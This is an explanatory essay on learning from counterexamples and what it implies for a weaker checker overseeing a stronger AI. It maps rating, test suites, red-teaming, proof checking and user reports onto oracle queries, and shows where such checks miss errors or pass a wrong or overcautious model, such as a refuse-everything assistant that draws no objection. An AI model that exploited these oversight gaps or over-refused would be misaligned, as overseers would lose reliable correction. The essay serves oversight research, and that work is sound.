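# What learning from counterexamples says about a weaker checker overseeing a stronger AI

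## Learning from a teacher who points out mistakes

Learning from counterexamples is a way of finding a correct rule or program by repeated correction. A learner proposes a candidate, and a checker looks for a case that the candidate gets wrong. The learner uses that case to revise the candidate, and the two repeat the process until the checker finds no more mistakes. The theory grew out of work in the 1960s on how anyone could learn a language from examples. Since the 2000s, programmers have used the method to have computers write parts of their code.

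Learning from counterexamples bears on AI because overseers can sometimes show that an AI system's work is wrong even when they could not have produced it themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 preprints on 372 mathematical problems, reporting results by an internal AI model. Less than a day later it had withdrawn three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single false step invalidates a proof, and spotting that step can take far less work than finding the proof did. The other 719 preprints are harder to judge, because one that had not been withdrawn after a day might be correct or might contain an error that nobody had found yet.

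Scalable oversight is the search for protocols with which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) split the task into two jobs. Suppose an AI can compute a function that captures what people want, but people cannot. One job is to train a model to compute that function, and the other is to check that the trained model does so. Lechner and colleagues argue that most of the literature has dealt with checking and largely ignored training. A counterexample helps with both, because it exposes a bad proposal and can be used to correct it. An overseer wants to know whether a long run of corrections ends in correct behaviour, or only in behaviour whose faults the overseer can no longer find.

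### One loop, run on a small program

Take a program that should give the number of matches in a row of squares, where neighbouring squares share a match. Its author has written most of it and left two holes:

`matches = ?? × squares + ??`

Each hole takes a whole number from 0 to 9, so there are 100 ways to complete the program, and the learner has to find the right one. The checker cannot do algebra, but it can use a box of matches to lay out every row of one to twenty squares and count the matches in each.

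| Round | Proposal | Checker's answer | Completions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × squares + 0 | Wrong for two squares: 7 matches, not 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 × squares + 5 | Wrong for one square: 4 matches, not 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 × squares + 1 | No error in any row | 1 |

The learner first proposes four matches per square, a natural mistake that ignores the matches squares share. This is right only for a row of one square. Once the learner hears that two squares take 7 matches, four completions remain: 0 × squares + 7, 1 × squares + 5, 2 × squares + 3 and 3 × squares + 1. The learner has no reason yet to prefer any of them and picks a wrong one. One more count is enough to identify the right one.

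Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, define a *concept* as a set of behaviours. In this case a behaviour is a pair, a row length and a number of matches, so the concept behind the opening proposal is the set containing (1, 4), (2, 8), (3, 12) and so on. Two programs with different code and the same outputs are one concept. The *concept class* is the set of all concepts the learner may propose, here the 100 completions. The *target* is the correct concept, which the learner does not know. The checker, which Jha and Seshia call an oracle, need only hold the specification "implicitly or explicitly", so it does not have to be able to write the target down. A person with a box of matches holds the specification implicitly.

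A *counterexample* is a specific behaviour that a proposal wrongly includes or wrongly leaves out. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) illustrates both kinds with poker. Someone learning which hands beat which proposes that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value. A teacher can object with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks, because the rule wrongly includes it, or with a queen-high hand that beats a jack-high one, because the rule wrongly leaves it out.

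The concepts still consistent with every answer so far make up the *version space*. In the matches example it shrinks from 100 to 4 to 1. How fast it shrinks depends a good deal on what the checker says. This checker gave the right number when it objected. If it had said only that 8 was wrong, the learner could have ruled out just the five completions that give 8, leaving 95. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* that users of AI models typically give this poorer kind of feedback, flagging a response as wrong without supplying a better one. The choice of case matters too. A row of ten squares takes 31 matches, and if the checker had started with that row, only the correct completion would have been left.

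### Why the loop ends, and what that takes

In the matches example, the loop has to end with the right program. Every counterexample rules out at least the program the learner just proposed, and the class has only 100 members, so the learner eventually runs out of wrong proposals. True answers never rule out the right program, and a checker who counts every row accepts no other. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, describe a system that completes real programs, and their argument relies on the number of inputs instead. At worst, every possible input is used as a counterexample, and by then the learner's answer needs no further checking.

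Each step of the argument leans on something that could fail. Had the author allowed only 0, 1 or 2 in the holes, no completion would be right, and the learner would run out of proposals without ever reaching a good one. Had the holes taken any whole number at all, the class would be infinite and the counting argument would be gone. Jha and Seshia note that termination is easy to guarantee for a finite class and not guaranteed for an infinite one. (An infinite class is not always fatal. Two counts would still settle the matches program, because two points fix a straight line.)

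The checker can also fail. A checker who built only single squares would accept "4 × squares + 0", which is a *false acceptance*. One who miscounted five matches in a single square would permanently reject the right program, which is a *false rejection*. The argument also fails if the learner forgets one correction while absorbing the next, because it could then return to an old mistake, and the loop might never end.

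Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the last proposal, and every earlier proposal was wrong. Those errors do no harm when the product is a matches program on a desk. But in the cycle that Braverman and colleagues have in mind, developers deploy a model, collect what users flag and release a revision, so each counterexample is an error that some user has already met. If one such error could do serious harm, the process may be unacceptable even if it is certain to end with a correct model.

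### Where the theory came from

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what it would take to learn a language from examples. His learner receives pieces of information one at a time, without end, and guesses the language after each. It *identifies the language in the limit* if from some point on all its guesses are the same and correct, even if it never knows that it has reached that point. Gold compared a learner who sees only correct sentences with one who sees all strings, each labelled as belonging to the language or not. From correct sentences alone, no method can learn even the class of regular languages, the simple patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. With labels, a learner can identify much richer classes. This is because correct sentences never contradict a guess that is too broad. A learner who thinks that every string belongs to the language, for example, will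 never see a correct sentence that shows the guess is wrong.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) applied Gold's contrast to AI. They treated the true statements as the unknown language and asked whether a detector could tell if a model ever produces anything outside it. A detector that sees only true statements must fail for most collections of candidate languages, but one that also sees false statements, labelled as false, can succeed for every countable collection. This too is success in the limit, and it depends on every statement eventually appearing with its label. The theorem is therefore good evidence about what kind of information a detector needs, but not about how much it needs.

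In the 1980s, Dana Angluin studied learners that can ask questions, unlike Gold's, which only receives examples. Her 1987 method learns a regular language exactly by asking a teacher two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed description of the whole language is right. If the description is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample. Her 1988 paper compared these with several other kinds of question. It also warned that a domain expert may well be unable to judge a whole description correctly, which matters for any human checker. Angluin suggested testing the description on random cases as a practical substitute.

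People who verify hardware and software arrived at much the same loop. Seshia (2015), in *Synthesis, Verification, and Inductive Learning*, traces the idea from Angluin to a method from 2000 for checking large systems, and then to the 2006 paper by Solar-Lezama and colleagues. In the 2000 method, false alarms show where a simplified model of the system needs more detail. The 2006 paper's language, SKETCH, lets a programmer write a program with holes alongside a slower version that is easy to recognize as correct. In one example, the program has to pick out the rightmost 0 in a string of bits. The programmer writes `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where each `??` is a hole, and the system fills the holes with 0 and 1.

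In SKETCH, the learner and the checker are both SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. The learner looks for numbers that work on all the inputs collected so far, and the checker looks for an input on which those numbers fail. This procedure is now called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS. SKETCH produced the most complex part of an implementation of AES, a standard cipher, in about an hour.

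By 2015 there were enough methods similar to CEGIS that Jha and Seshia wanted a general theory of them. They use the term *oracle-guided inductive synthesis* (OGIS) for any procedure in which a learner finds a program by querying an oracle. They also point out that the source of answers is a fixed part of the problem in ordinary machine learning, whereas in synthesis, whoever builds the system also designs the oracle. Anyone who sets up oversight for an AI has a similar freedom, and can change what the checker sees and what it has to decide, for instance by having two AIs debate in front of it.

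These authors proved their theorems for program synthesis and learning theory. Applying them to the oversight of an AI takes further assumptions: that the right behaviour is among those the model can learn, that the checker's verdicts are true, that the checker finds an error whenever there is one, and that training changes the model as a correction changes the learner in the theory. Any of these may be false of a real system. Jha and Seshia allow that the oracle may be a human user, and Braverman and colleagues write with deployed language models in mind, but neither team assesses a scheme for overseeing a stronger AI, so applying their results to one is an inference from their work.

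### A severity cut-off and a forbidden phrase

The same loop can go very differently for two classes with the same number of rules. For example, an AI assistant might have to learn which of 1,024 possible rules determines when to refuse a request.

In the *cut-off example*, every request has a severity from 1 to 1,024. The assistant must refuse all requests above some cut-off and answer the rest, but it knows only that the cut-off is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. Suppose the cut-off is 700 and the assistant proposes 500. It would then wrongly refuse requests from 501 to 700, and the checker can object with any request in that range. If the checker says that the assistant should have answered a request of severity 650, this removes every cut-off below 650 from the version space. If the assistant instead proposed 800, it would wrongly answer requests from 701 to 800.

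In the *single-phrase example*, the assistant must refuse exactly one of 1,024 phrases and answer all the others. Angluin used this class with binary strings instead of phrases, and Braverman and colleagues call it a canonical example of how badly the loop can go. The refusing assistant is only an illustration of it. Suppose the forbidden phrase is number 600 and the assistant proposes to refuse number 17. The proposal is wrong about two phrases. The checker can object that the assistant refused phrase 17, which is harmless. That removes one candidate but doesn't help the learner choose among the others. Or the checker can object that the assistant answered phrase 600, and the learner then knows the target. The uninformative objection is much easier to find, because the assistant refuses only one phrase, which anyone can inspect, while the phrase it should have refused is among the 1,023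 it answers.

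## Describing an oversight scheme as a learner and an oracle

In the matches program and the two refusal examples, the checker looked at a whole proposal and objected to one case. Most overseers of real AI systems only rate one answer, run a fixed set of tests or wait for complaints. Whether a theorem about counterexamples applies to such a scheme depends on exactly which question the checker answers, so the first step is to describe the scheme formally.

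### The four parts of a synthesis problem

Jha and Seshia define a synthesis problem by a concept class, a domain of examples, a specification and an oracle interface. In the cut-off example, the *domain* is the 1,024 possible request severities. A concept is the set of severities that the assistant answers, so the *concept class* contains 1,024 sets, one for each cut-off. The *specification* is the set of all correct concepts, which here has one member, the set of severities from 1 to 700. The *oracle interface* lists the kinds of question the learner may ask and the kinds of reply that fit each one. The learner knows the concept class but can learn about the domain and the specification only through the interface.

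A solution consists of a learner and an oracle. At each step, the learner takes the record of all questions and answers so far and produces a new question and its current best concept. The oracle takes the same record and the new question and produces an answer. The pair solves the problem if, from some point on, the learner's concept stays the same and belongs to the specification.

The specification is a set of concepts, not simply a set of allowed behaviours. Engineers usually write the simpler kind, but Jha and Seshia point out that some requirements, including certain security policies, don't fit that form. For example, robots that meet in warehouse corridors may always pass each other on the left or always on the right, and both policies are correct. Any single pass on either side is then acceptable, because it belongs to a correct policy. A robot that switches between sides will cause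 collisions, yet a checker who judged its passes one by one would approve them all.

Designers of oversight schemes mostly vary the interface. *Confirmation bias* describes the published protocols as differing in how the systems interact and what information each can access. Both differences concern who may ask what, and what the other party can see when it replies.

### The questions a learner can ask

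Jha and Seshia list seven common types of query. The smallest is the *membership query*, in which the learner asks about one example, such as whether the assistant should answer a request of severity 650. The reply is yes or no, which is one bit of information. In a *positive witness query*, the learner asks the oracle for any request that the assistant should answer, and in a *negative witness query*, for any that it should refuse.

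To make a membership query, the learner first has to construct the case it wants to ask about. Angluin gives the example of X-rays of possible tumours. An expert could classify them, but a learning system might be unable to produce a realistic X-ray with just the features it wants to ask about. Similarly, someone who wants to know how an AI agent should act during a bank failure needs a convincing bank failure to show the overseer.

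Two further types concern whole concepts. In a *counterexample query*, the learner submits a concept and asks whether the oracle has an example that shows it to be wrong. Any error that the oracle reports is real, but the oracle may miss errors. In a *correctness query* it may not: if the concept is wrong, the oracle must produce a counterexample, so a reply without one means that the concept is right. The correctness query has two special cases:

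- An *equivalence query* applies when there is only one correct concept. The counterexample can be something that the proposal wrongly includes or something that it wrongly leaves out.
- A *subsumption query* applies when several concepts are correct. The counterexample is always something that the proposal wrongly includes. Angluin calls this a subset query, and her list also has a superset query, which asks for something wrongly left out.

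In a *crafted correctness query*, the learner writes both the concept and the specification, and asks whether the concept satisfies the specification. General-purpose verifiers can answer such queries. An AI system is in effect asking one when it submits a program with its own formal statement of what the program should do. A yes means only that the program satisfies that statement, so somebody still has to compare the statement with what people wanted.

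The last type, the *distinguishing input query*, lets the learner put off the correctness query, which judges a whole program, until only one candidate is left. The learner gives the oracle the examples seen so far and a concept that fits them, and asks whether any other concept in the class fits them too. If one does, the oracle returns that concept and an input on which the two differ. In the matches example, both 1 × squares + 5 and 3 × squares + 1 give 7 matches for two squares. For one square they give 6 and 4, so counting the matches in one square decides between them. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) used learning from an oracle to work out what deliberately obscured malware does. Jha and Seshia cite such malware as a case where checking a candidate against a full specification is hard.

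This arrangement suits a weak checker because a machine can search for the rival and the person answers only a small question. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) built a version in which a language model supplies candidate programs, an algorithm picks the input whose output should best tell them apart, and an oracle, such as the user, supplies that output. On CodeARC, a benchmark for recovering hidden programs, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over an agent that used the language model alone, with up to 10.5 fewer examples. It can still settle on a wrong program if no question exposes the error.

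Real methods combine these types. Angluin's 1987 method uses membership and equivalence queries. Jha and Seshia describe CEGIS as using positive witness queries and counterexample queries. They chose the weaker counterexample query because many working CEGIS systems have a verifier that can find bugs but cannot confirm that a program is correct.

### Five oversight schemes in these terms

The translations in this table are inferences from the definitions, except that Braverman and colleagues have themselves modelled user feedback as queries.

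| Scheme | What the checker examines | Query it answers | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating single outputs | One output | Membership | That output is acceptable |
| Running a test suite | Outputs on a fixed list of inputs | A batch of membership queries | There is no error on the list |
| Red-teaming a model before release | Whatever the testers think of trying | Counterexample | The testers found no error |
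| Machine-checking a proof | Every step of one proof | Membership, for the proof; a yes also settles correctness for a program if the theorem covers all its inputs | The theorem holds as stated |
| User reports after deployment | Outputs that users see and can judge | Counterexample | No user has reported an error |

Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, writes the goal of program synthesis as a formula:

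∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x))

There is a program P whose output P(x) meets the specification φ for every input x. Someone who rates an output checks φ(x, P(x)) for one program and one input, while someone who approves a model for release asserts that the model meets φ on every input, including those nobody has tried.

How much a checker can infer from a rating about other inputs depends entirely on the class of possible rules. Suppose an assistant answers every request up to some cut-off severity and refuses the rest, and the checker confirms that it was right to answer a request of severity 700 and right to refuse one of severity 701. Those two ratings prove the whole rule correct. If the assistant might instead follow any rule for the 1,024 severities, the same two ratings give no information about the other 1,022. An overseer who generalises from a sample of good answers is relying on an assumption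 about which rules the model could be following, whether or not anyone has stated it.

A test suite has the same limit, although its list is longer. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) reviews methods that judge AI-written code by existing tests. A sufficiently rich and well-made suite is a reliable stand-in for correctness, but small suites systematically overestimate the quality of the code. This is because a missing test can only hide errors.

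In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. Any misbehavior they find is a true counterexample. If they find none, the oracle replies with what Jha and Seshia write as ⊥, which is the same reply however long the search lasted.

Proof checking is the strongest scheme in the table, but how much a valid proof covers depends on the theorem. If an AI system proves a theorem about prime numbers, the checker's verdict applies only to that proof, not to the system's next one. A valid proof that a sorting program works on every list covers all of the program's inputs. A rejected proof is less informative, because it reveals a faulty step without identifying a list that the program sorts wrongly, and the program may well be correct.

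Braverman and colleagues treat user reports as answers to equivalence queries, but they let users accept a model before it is exactly right, so acceptance means only that the model is good enough for them. That makes these queries closer to what Jha and Seshia call counterexample queries. Users may also be unable to notice some errors, such as a wrong dosage in a plausible medical answer, however much they use the model.

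### A checker that only flags violations

Many safety checks test only for forbidden behaviour. Jha and Seshia take this kind of specification as their standard case. It consists of one set of permitted behaviours, and a program is valid if everything it does lies within that set. A program that does nothing is therefore valid, whatever the set contains.

Suppose the checker in the cut-off example objects only when the assistant answers a request it should have refused. An assistant with a cut-off of 1, which refuses nearly everything, would never receive an objection. A permissive learner that started at 1,024 and moved after each objection to the highest cut-off still possible would do better, stopping at 700. But it would have given a harmful answer for every objection, and the checker's replies would provide no evidence that 700 is a better cut-off than 1.

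Reports of violations never contradict a guess that is too narrow, which is Gold's difficulty in reverse. CEGIS as Jha and Seshia define it therefore includes positive witness queries, in which the oracle keeps supplying examples of behaviour that the program should have. The learner must include them all, and in Jha and Seshia's theory the oracle eventually supplies every positive example. If the checker stops early, having shown only that the assistant should answer requests up to severity 400, every cut-off from 400 to 700 passes both tests.

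A scheme built on red-teaming alone therefore cannot reject a useless model. The overseer has to specify what the model should do as well as what it must not do, and for a general assistant, the list of things it should do may be much longer.

### What "weaker" can mean

People who work on scalable oversight usually call the checker weaker without saying in what respect. At least four differences matter here.

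The checker may have *less computation* than the AI, as in the protocols of *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), where the verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to carry it out. It may instead have *less knowledge*. The same paper leaves for future work the case of a verifier that lacks even a description of the computation, and connects this case with training an AI on tasks that people cannot perform themselves. More computing time would help the first verifier but not the second, which has no description of what to compute.

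Experiments with AI checkers suggest that the distinction matters in practice. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one language model to detect another's wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, a checker the same size as the first model but from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, detection tended to improve as the checker's advantage over the first model grew (correlation 0.63). The paper's explanation is that checking factual answers requires knowledge that the first model lacks.

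A checker can work with only partial knowledge of the target. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, note that a teacher could test a proposal against properties it knows the target has and return any violation. In their own experiments, though, language models learned regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, from a teacher that had the correct pattern and computed exactly where each proposal differed from it. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 3.2% to 38.1% in one set and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. These results are good evidence that language models can use counterexamples, but they were obtained with a teacher that knew the answer.

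*Less memory* is easier to overlook. Jha and Seshia study a learner that cannot store all its past examples, but their oracle always receives the whole record of the dialogue. A human rater who sees one answer at a time lacks that record, and so cannot notice that an assistant has contradicted an earlier answer or that today's verdict conflicts with one from last week.

Finally, the checker may have *less ability to propose*. The person with the box of matches could not have found the formula, but could count every row. This is the least harmful kind of weakness, and the method handles it best. Showing that an overseer is weak in this sense does not show that the result covers the other kinds. Unreliability is a separate problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it with two rates per round, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries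 out the check incorrectly.

None of these weaknesses appears in Jha and Seshia's definitions, which do not compare the strength of the learner and the oracle. In practice, people who build synthesis systems often add an oracle because it is better than the learner at something. Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, tested solvers on writing 76 as a product of three primes. A standard solver failed, but theirs succeeded in under a second with an oracle that could recognise primes.

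The oracle's search is also often harder than the learner's. *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete* (Kim, 2024) ranks such tasks by how far they are beyond what any algorithm can decide. For a full programming language, deciding whether some program fits a finite list of examples is as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Deciding whether a proposed program has a counterexample is one level harder. Even with a device that solved the halting problem, an algorithm could confirm that a counterexample exists but could not always confirm that none does. One reason is that a program can be wrong by running forever on some input, which no one can confirm just by running it.

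Kim's ranking concerns the worst case for unrestricted programs. Checking twenty rows of matches is trivial, and Liu and colleagues' teacher could compare two patterns quickly with standard software. But for open-ended AI behaviour, there is no reason to expect the checker's task to be the easier one. It may be feasible to propose a policy and to judge one of its outputs, but not to find its rare failures, and whether a scheme works can depend on how hard that search is.

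### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems require the checker's answers to be true, its search to be complete, and the learner to be *consistent*, meaning that each new proposal fits all the answers so far. Anyone applying the theorems must also know the class.

The last condition is awkward for a neural network. Braverman and colleagues suggest treating a fixed architecture as the class, since training changes only the parameters. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, so its class is finite. But nobody can list the behaviours in that class or tell whether it includes the right one.

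Before these conditions matter, a fixed target must exist and lie in the class. Otherwise the loop has no correct answer to reach, however good the checker is.

### When the target is outside the class

In the matches program whose holes allow only 0, 1 and 2, a single square takes 4 matches, which leaves one completion, 2 × squares + 2. Two squares take 7 matches, which rules out that completion and leaves the version space empty. Both counts were true and the learner made no mistake, but the correct program was not among the completions the holes allowed.

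Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems*, show that with a richer class, it can take more examples to reveal that no program in the class is correct. Their target is 2x + 2. In the first class, every program computes a multiple of 3x, so its output for x = 1 is a multiple of 3. The correct output is 4, so this one example empties the version space. The second class adds multiples of 2x and if-then rules. Now 4x fits the first example, and the learner can propose it. The next example, an output of 6 for x = 2, rules out 4x and all the remaining programs.

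In these cases the learner at least finds out that its class contains no correct candidate. With an infinite class it may never find out. Kim describes a language in which a program can compare its input with fixed numbers and output fixed numbers, but cannot copy the input, which is the task. A learner can propose a program that handles 1, then one that handles 1 and 2, then one that handles 1, 2 and 3. Each proposal fits all the corrections so far but fails on the first number larger than any it mentions. The checker can therefore supply true counterexamples forever without emptying the version space.

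A long history of successful corrections is weak evidence that a model can learn the right policy. A learner whose class does not contain the target can seem to be making progress, because it fixes every reported error and the next error is always new. A learner whose class does contain the target can produce the same record for a long time before it succeeds. Kim proves that no algorithm can always recognise within a finite time that a synthesis problem has no solution, even if it can get a perfect check of any single program.

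Chan and Cotterell's method has a softer version of the same condition. It uses the probability that a language model gives each program instead of a sharp boundary around the class. The target's probability must be above zero, but that doesn't guarantee success. The method returns the wrong answer exactly when some group of programs that behave alike on the test inputs fits every reply and started out more probable than the target's group. A correct policy with a low initial probability can therefore be rejected in favor of a more probable wrong one, unless the checker asks about a case on which they differ.

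### Whether human intentions are a fixed target

Chan and Cotterell also assume that the target is "unknown but fixed". This is reasonable for a spreadsheet user who knows how a column of names should look, but much less clearly so when the target is how an AI assistant should behave towards everyone who might use it.

This description allows for some vagueness in people's intentions. If people would be content with any of several policies, the specification contains all of them. People also don't have to decide everything they want in advance, because Braverman and colleagues' results still hold if the target changes between rounds, provided that each new target agrees with all the counterexamples already given. An overseer who has never thought about some type of request can decide when it comes up.

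The theory cannot accommodate a checker that changes its mind. Suppose the checker says on Monday that the assistant should answer requests of severity 650, and on Friday, after a scandal, that it should refuse those of severity 640. Each answer was sincere when given, but no cut-off fits both, so the version space is empty. It would also be empty if the target were outside the class or if one of the answers were a slip. The learner cannot tell these three causes apart, although they call for different remedies. Polgreen and colleagues encountered a logical version of this problem. Under their definitions, an oracle that contradicts itself can make a problem both solvable and unsolvable. Their solving procedure therefore requires oracles that always give the same answer to the same question.

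Groups raise a further difficulty because their answers can be stable and still fit nothing in the class. Suppose three reviewers rank three policies. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. By majority vote, the panel prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, which Braverman and colleagues raise as a hazard for a learner that combines candidate rankings by majority, and it affects a panel of checkers in the same way. The panel would vote the same way tomorrow, so its target is fixed, but no ranking matches it. Enlarging the class to allow any set of pairwise preferences would bring the target inside it, but a learner that found the target would still not know which policy to choose.

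A designer can keep the target fixed by defining it as, for example, whatever a named panel would decide after a set procedure, or whatever satisfies a written formal statement. This is sensible, and people already do it for machine-checked proofs. But any guarantee then covers only agreement with the panel or the statement. If the panel has misjudged what people want, a loop that works perfectly will reproduce the misjudgement.

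## Whether the loop can reach a correct answer at all

The argument that the loop must end with a correct answer assumed that the class is finite. Many natural classes are infinite, because tasks and instructions can have any length. In an infinite class, whether the learner reaches the target depends on how it chooses its proposals and which errors the checker can find.

### Success that nobody can see

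Suppose an AI agent is permitted to run only finitely many of an unlimited number of possible commands, and nobody has told it how many. The overseer approves the permitted commands one at a time, in no particular order, and at each stage the agent proposes to run exactly those approved so far. When the overseer approves the last one, the proposal becomes correct and never changes again. The agent cannot know that this has happened, because a record of twelve approvals looks the same whether or not a thirteenth is coming.

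Jha and Seshia say that such a learner has *converged*, which is success in the limit as Gold defined it. They mention one case in which the learner can recognise this, which is when the target is finite. Their oracle never repeats a *positive example*, meaning a behaviour that belongs to the target, so it eventually has none left to give. An overseer who can say that there are no more examples provides the same signal. If the target is infinite, the examples never run out, so the learner never gets this signal.

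A lack of objections from the checker doesn't show that the agent's proposal is correct either, because in Jha and Seshia's version of CEGIS the checker objects only to behaviour that a proposal wrongly includes. Only another approval could show that the proposal leaves out behaviour it should include.

Still, a simple strategy converges for a very wide range of infinite classes. It needs an endless list of all the candidates and a program that decides whether a given candidate includes a given behaviour. Call a class that has both a *listed class*. The learner always proposes the first candidate on the list that fits everything it has heard. The checker objects to a candidate that includes too much, and a positive example eventually rules out one that includes too little. The learner therefore discards every wrong candidate ahead of the target, reaches the target after finitely many steps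 and stays there. *Iterative Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* (Jain and Kinber, 2006) calls this identification by enumeration. The strategy also requires a full supply of positive examples, a checker that finds an error whenever there is one, and a learner that remembers every answer.

A learner whose proposals fit all the answers so far may still never reach the correct rule. Suppose that the commands are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that all of them are permitted, and that the class also contains every rule of the form "permit commands up to number n". A cautious learner that always proposes the smallest set that fits would permit commands up to 5, then up to 9, then up to 30, and so on, without ever trying the rule that permits them all.

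### Four kinds of checker

Jha and Seshia study how the errors a checker reports affect what can be learned. They number all possible behaviours, for instance from shortest to longest, and compare which classes are learnable with each of four checkers. A class is learnable if some learner converges to every target in it, whatever order the examples come in and whichever of the permitted errors the checker picks. The last two columns of the table show their results relative to a checker that may report any error.

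| Checker | What it reports | Learner with finite memory | Learner with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Any error in the proposal | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Minimal | The lowest-numbered error | Same classes | Same classes |
| Constant-bounded | Any error below a fixed number | Fewer classes | Fewer classes |
| Positive-bounded | Any error below the highest positive example so far | Some classes gained, others lost | Fewer classes |

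Both bounded checkers resemble real testing methods. Bounded model checking, a way of verifying hardware and software, searches for failures within a fixed number of steps. Engineers often simulate a design for only as long as the longest run they know to be good. If every error in a proposal lies beyond the bound, the checker reports nothing, just as it would for a proposal without errors.

A learner with *finite memory* keeps its current proposal and some notes, and at each step it receives one positive example and one reply. In Jain and Kinber's version, the notes are part of the proposal, so they must stop growing for the learner to converge. Jain and Kinber made a large part of this comparison before Jha and Seshia did. Several of Jha and Seshia's proofs need repairs, and one entry in the table holds only for classes wider than the ones they consider.

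### Why the smallest error gives no extra power

*Are There Good Mistakes* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) gives an example in which minimal counterexamples look much more useful than arbitrary ones. The target is the rectangle of grid points whose coordinates both lie between −1 and 1. The learner's first guess is the whole grid. A checker that always reports the error nearest the centre could answer (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which together locate all four sides. A checker that reports arbitrary errors might answer (5000, 3000), which gives very little information about where the sides are.

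Yet the two checkers make the same classes learnable. A minimal counterexample is still a counterexample, so any learner that can learn from arbitrary counterexamples can learn from minimal ones. To prove the converse, we need to show that a learner given arbitrary counterexamples can find the minimal one itself.

Suppose the target contains every number except 1, 5 and 7. The learner proposes {4, 5, 6, 7}, and the checker objects to 7. The learner then asks about the numbers in its proposal one at a time, starting with the smallest. The checker accepts {4} and objects to {5}, so 5 is the smallest error. This search always ends, because the learner already knows of one error, in this case 7.

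The later version of Jha and Seshia's proof omits the restriction to numbers in the proposal, so the learner asks about {0}, then {1}, and so on. The checker would object to {1}, and the learner would take 1 for the smallest error although its proposal never included 1. The 2014 version has the restriction and is correct on this point. Jha and Seshia also suggest speeding up the search by repeatedly halving the range. That fails if the learner asks about single numbers, because if the checker accepts {6}, the smallest error could still be above or below 6. It works if the learner asks about all the numbers in its proposal up to a chosen number. The checker objects to {4, 5} and accepts {4}, so the smallest error is 5.

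New positive examples keep arriving during the search, which is a problem for a learner with finite memory. To solve this, Jain and Kinber have the learner queue these examples and keep a table of the smallest errors found so far. The learner being imitated converges, so it makes only finitely many different proposals. Eventually the table covers all of them, and the queue empties. The proof never uses the particular error the checker names, only the fact that there is one. So a checker who can say only "something in this is wrong" makes as many classes learnable as one who always picks the smallest error, though the learner may need many more queries.

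### Questions about things outside the class

In this proof, the learner asks about sets that it might not be allowed to propose as answers. A single grid point counts as a tiny rectangle, but a rectangle cut off at some distance from the centre may not be a rectangle. If the class contains only sets of the form "all severities up to some cut-off", then the set containing only severity 5 is not in the class.

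The proof no longer works if the learner may propose only members of the class. With unlimited memory, this restriction makes no difference for listed classes, because identification by enumeration proposes only members of the class and can use any counterexample. But Jain and Kinber prove that a finite-memory learner with an arbitrary checker can learn every listed class if it may make proposals outside the class, and cannot learn some listed classes under the restriction.

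This freedom helps because a finite-memory learner working through the list may discard a positive example and later move on to a candidate that lacks it. If the example never comes up again, the mistake will go undetected, because the checker flags only things wrongly included. A learner that can go outside the class can avoid this by adding everything already known to be correct to its next candidate. Once the checker has passed a proposal, the learner can safely discard the examples in it, because the proposal records them. The additions don't change the target when the learner reaches it on the list, because they all belong to it already.

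Jain and Kinber's survey *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (2007) also considers a learner with unlimited memory that may ask whether sets other than its current proposal lie within the target. With finitely many such questions, it can learn exactly the sets it could learn from counterexamples to its own proposals, but with infinitely many, it can learn every set whose members some program can list.

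Overseers can often ask such questions without building a new model. For example, to ask about a policy cut off at ten steps, they can tell testers to look only at tasks of up to ten steps. This works even if training could not produce the cut-off policy.

### Errors beyond a fixed limit

Jha and Seshia show that a constant-bounded checker is weaker by using sets that contain all numbers above some cut-off. Suppose that the checker can report only errors below 1,000 and that the target contains every number above 3,000. If the learner proposes every number above 2,000, it wrongly includes 2,001 to 3,000, but the checker can't report any of those errors. It would also report nothing if the true cut-off were 2,500 or 10,000, so a learner that relied on its reports could never tell these targets apart.

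But the learner also receives positive examples, which are enough to learn any set in this family. It can propose every number from the smallest example upwards, which is correct once the smallest member of the target has appeared. A learner with a constant-bounded checker therefore fails on this family only if it sees no positive examples, so the printed proof does not hold.

The theorem itself is true and can be proved with a class that Jha and Seshia discuss in 2014. In the single-phrase example, phrases can now have any length, and the assistant must either answer all of them or refuse exactly one. With an arbitrary checker, one correction is enough. The assistant proposes to answer every phrase, and if the checker objects, it names the forbidden one.

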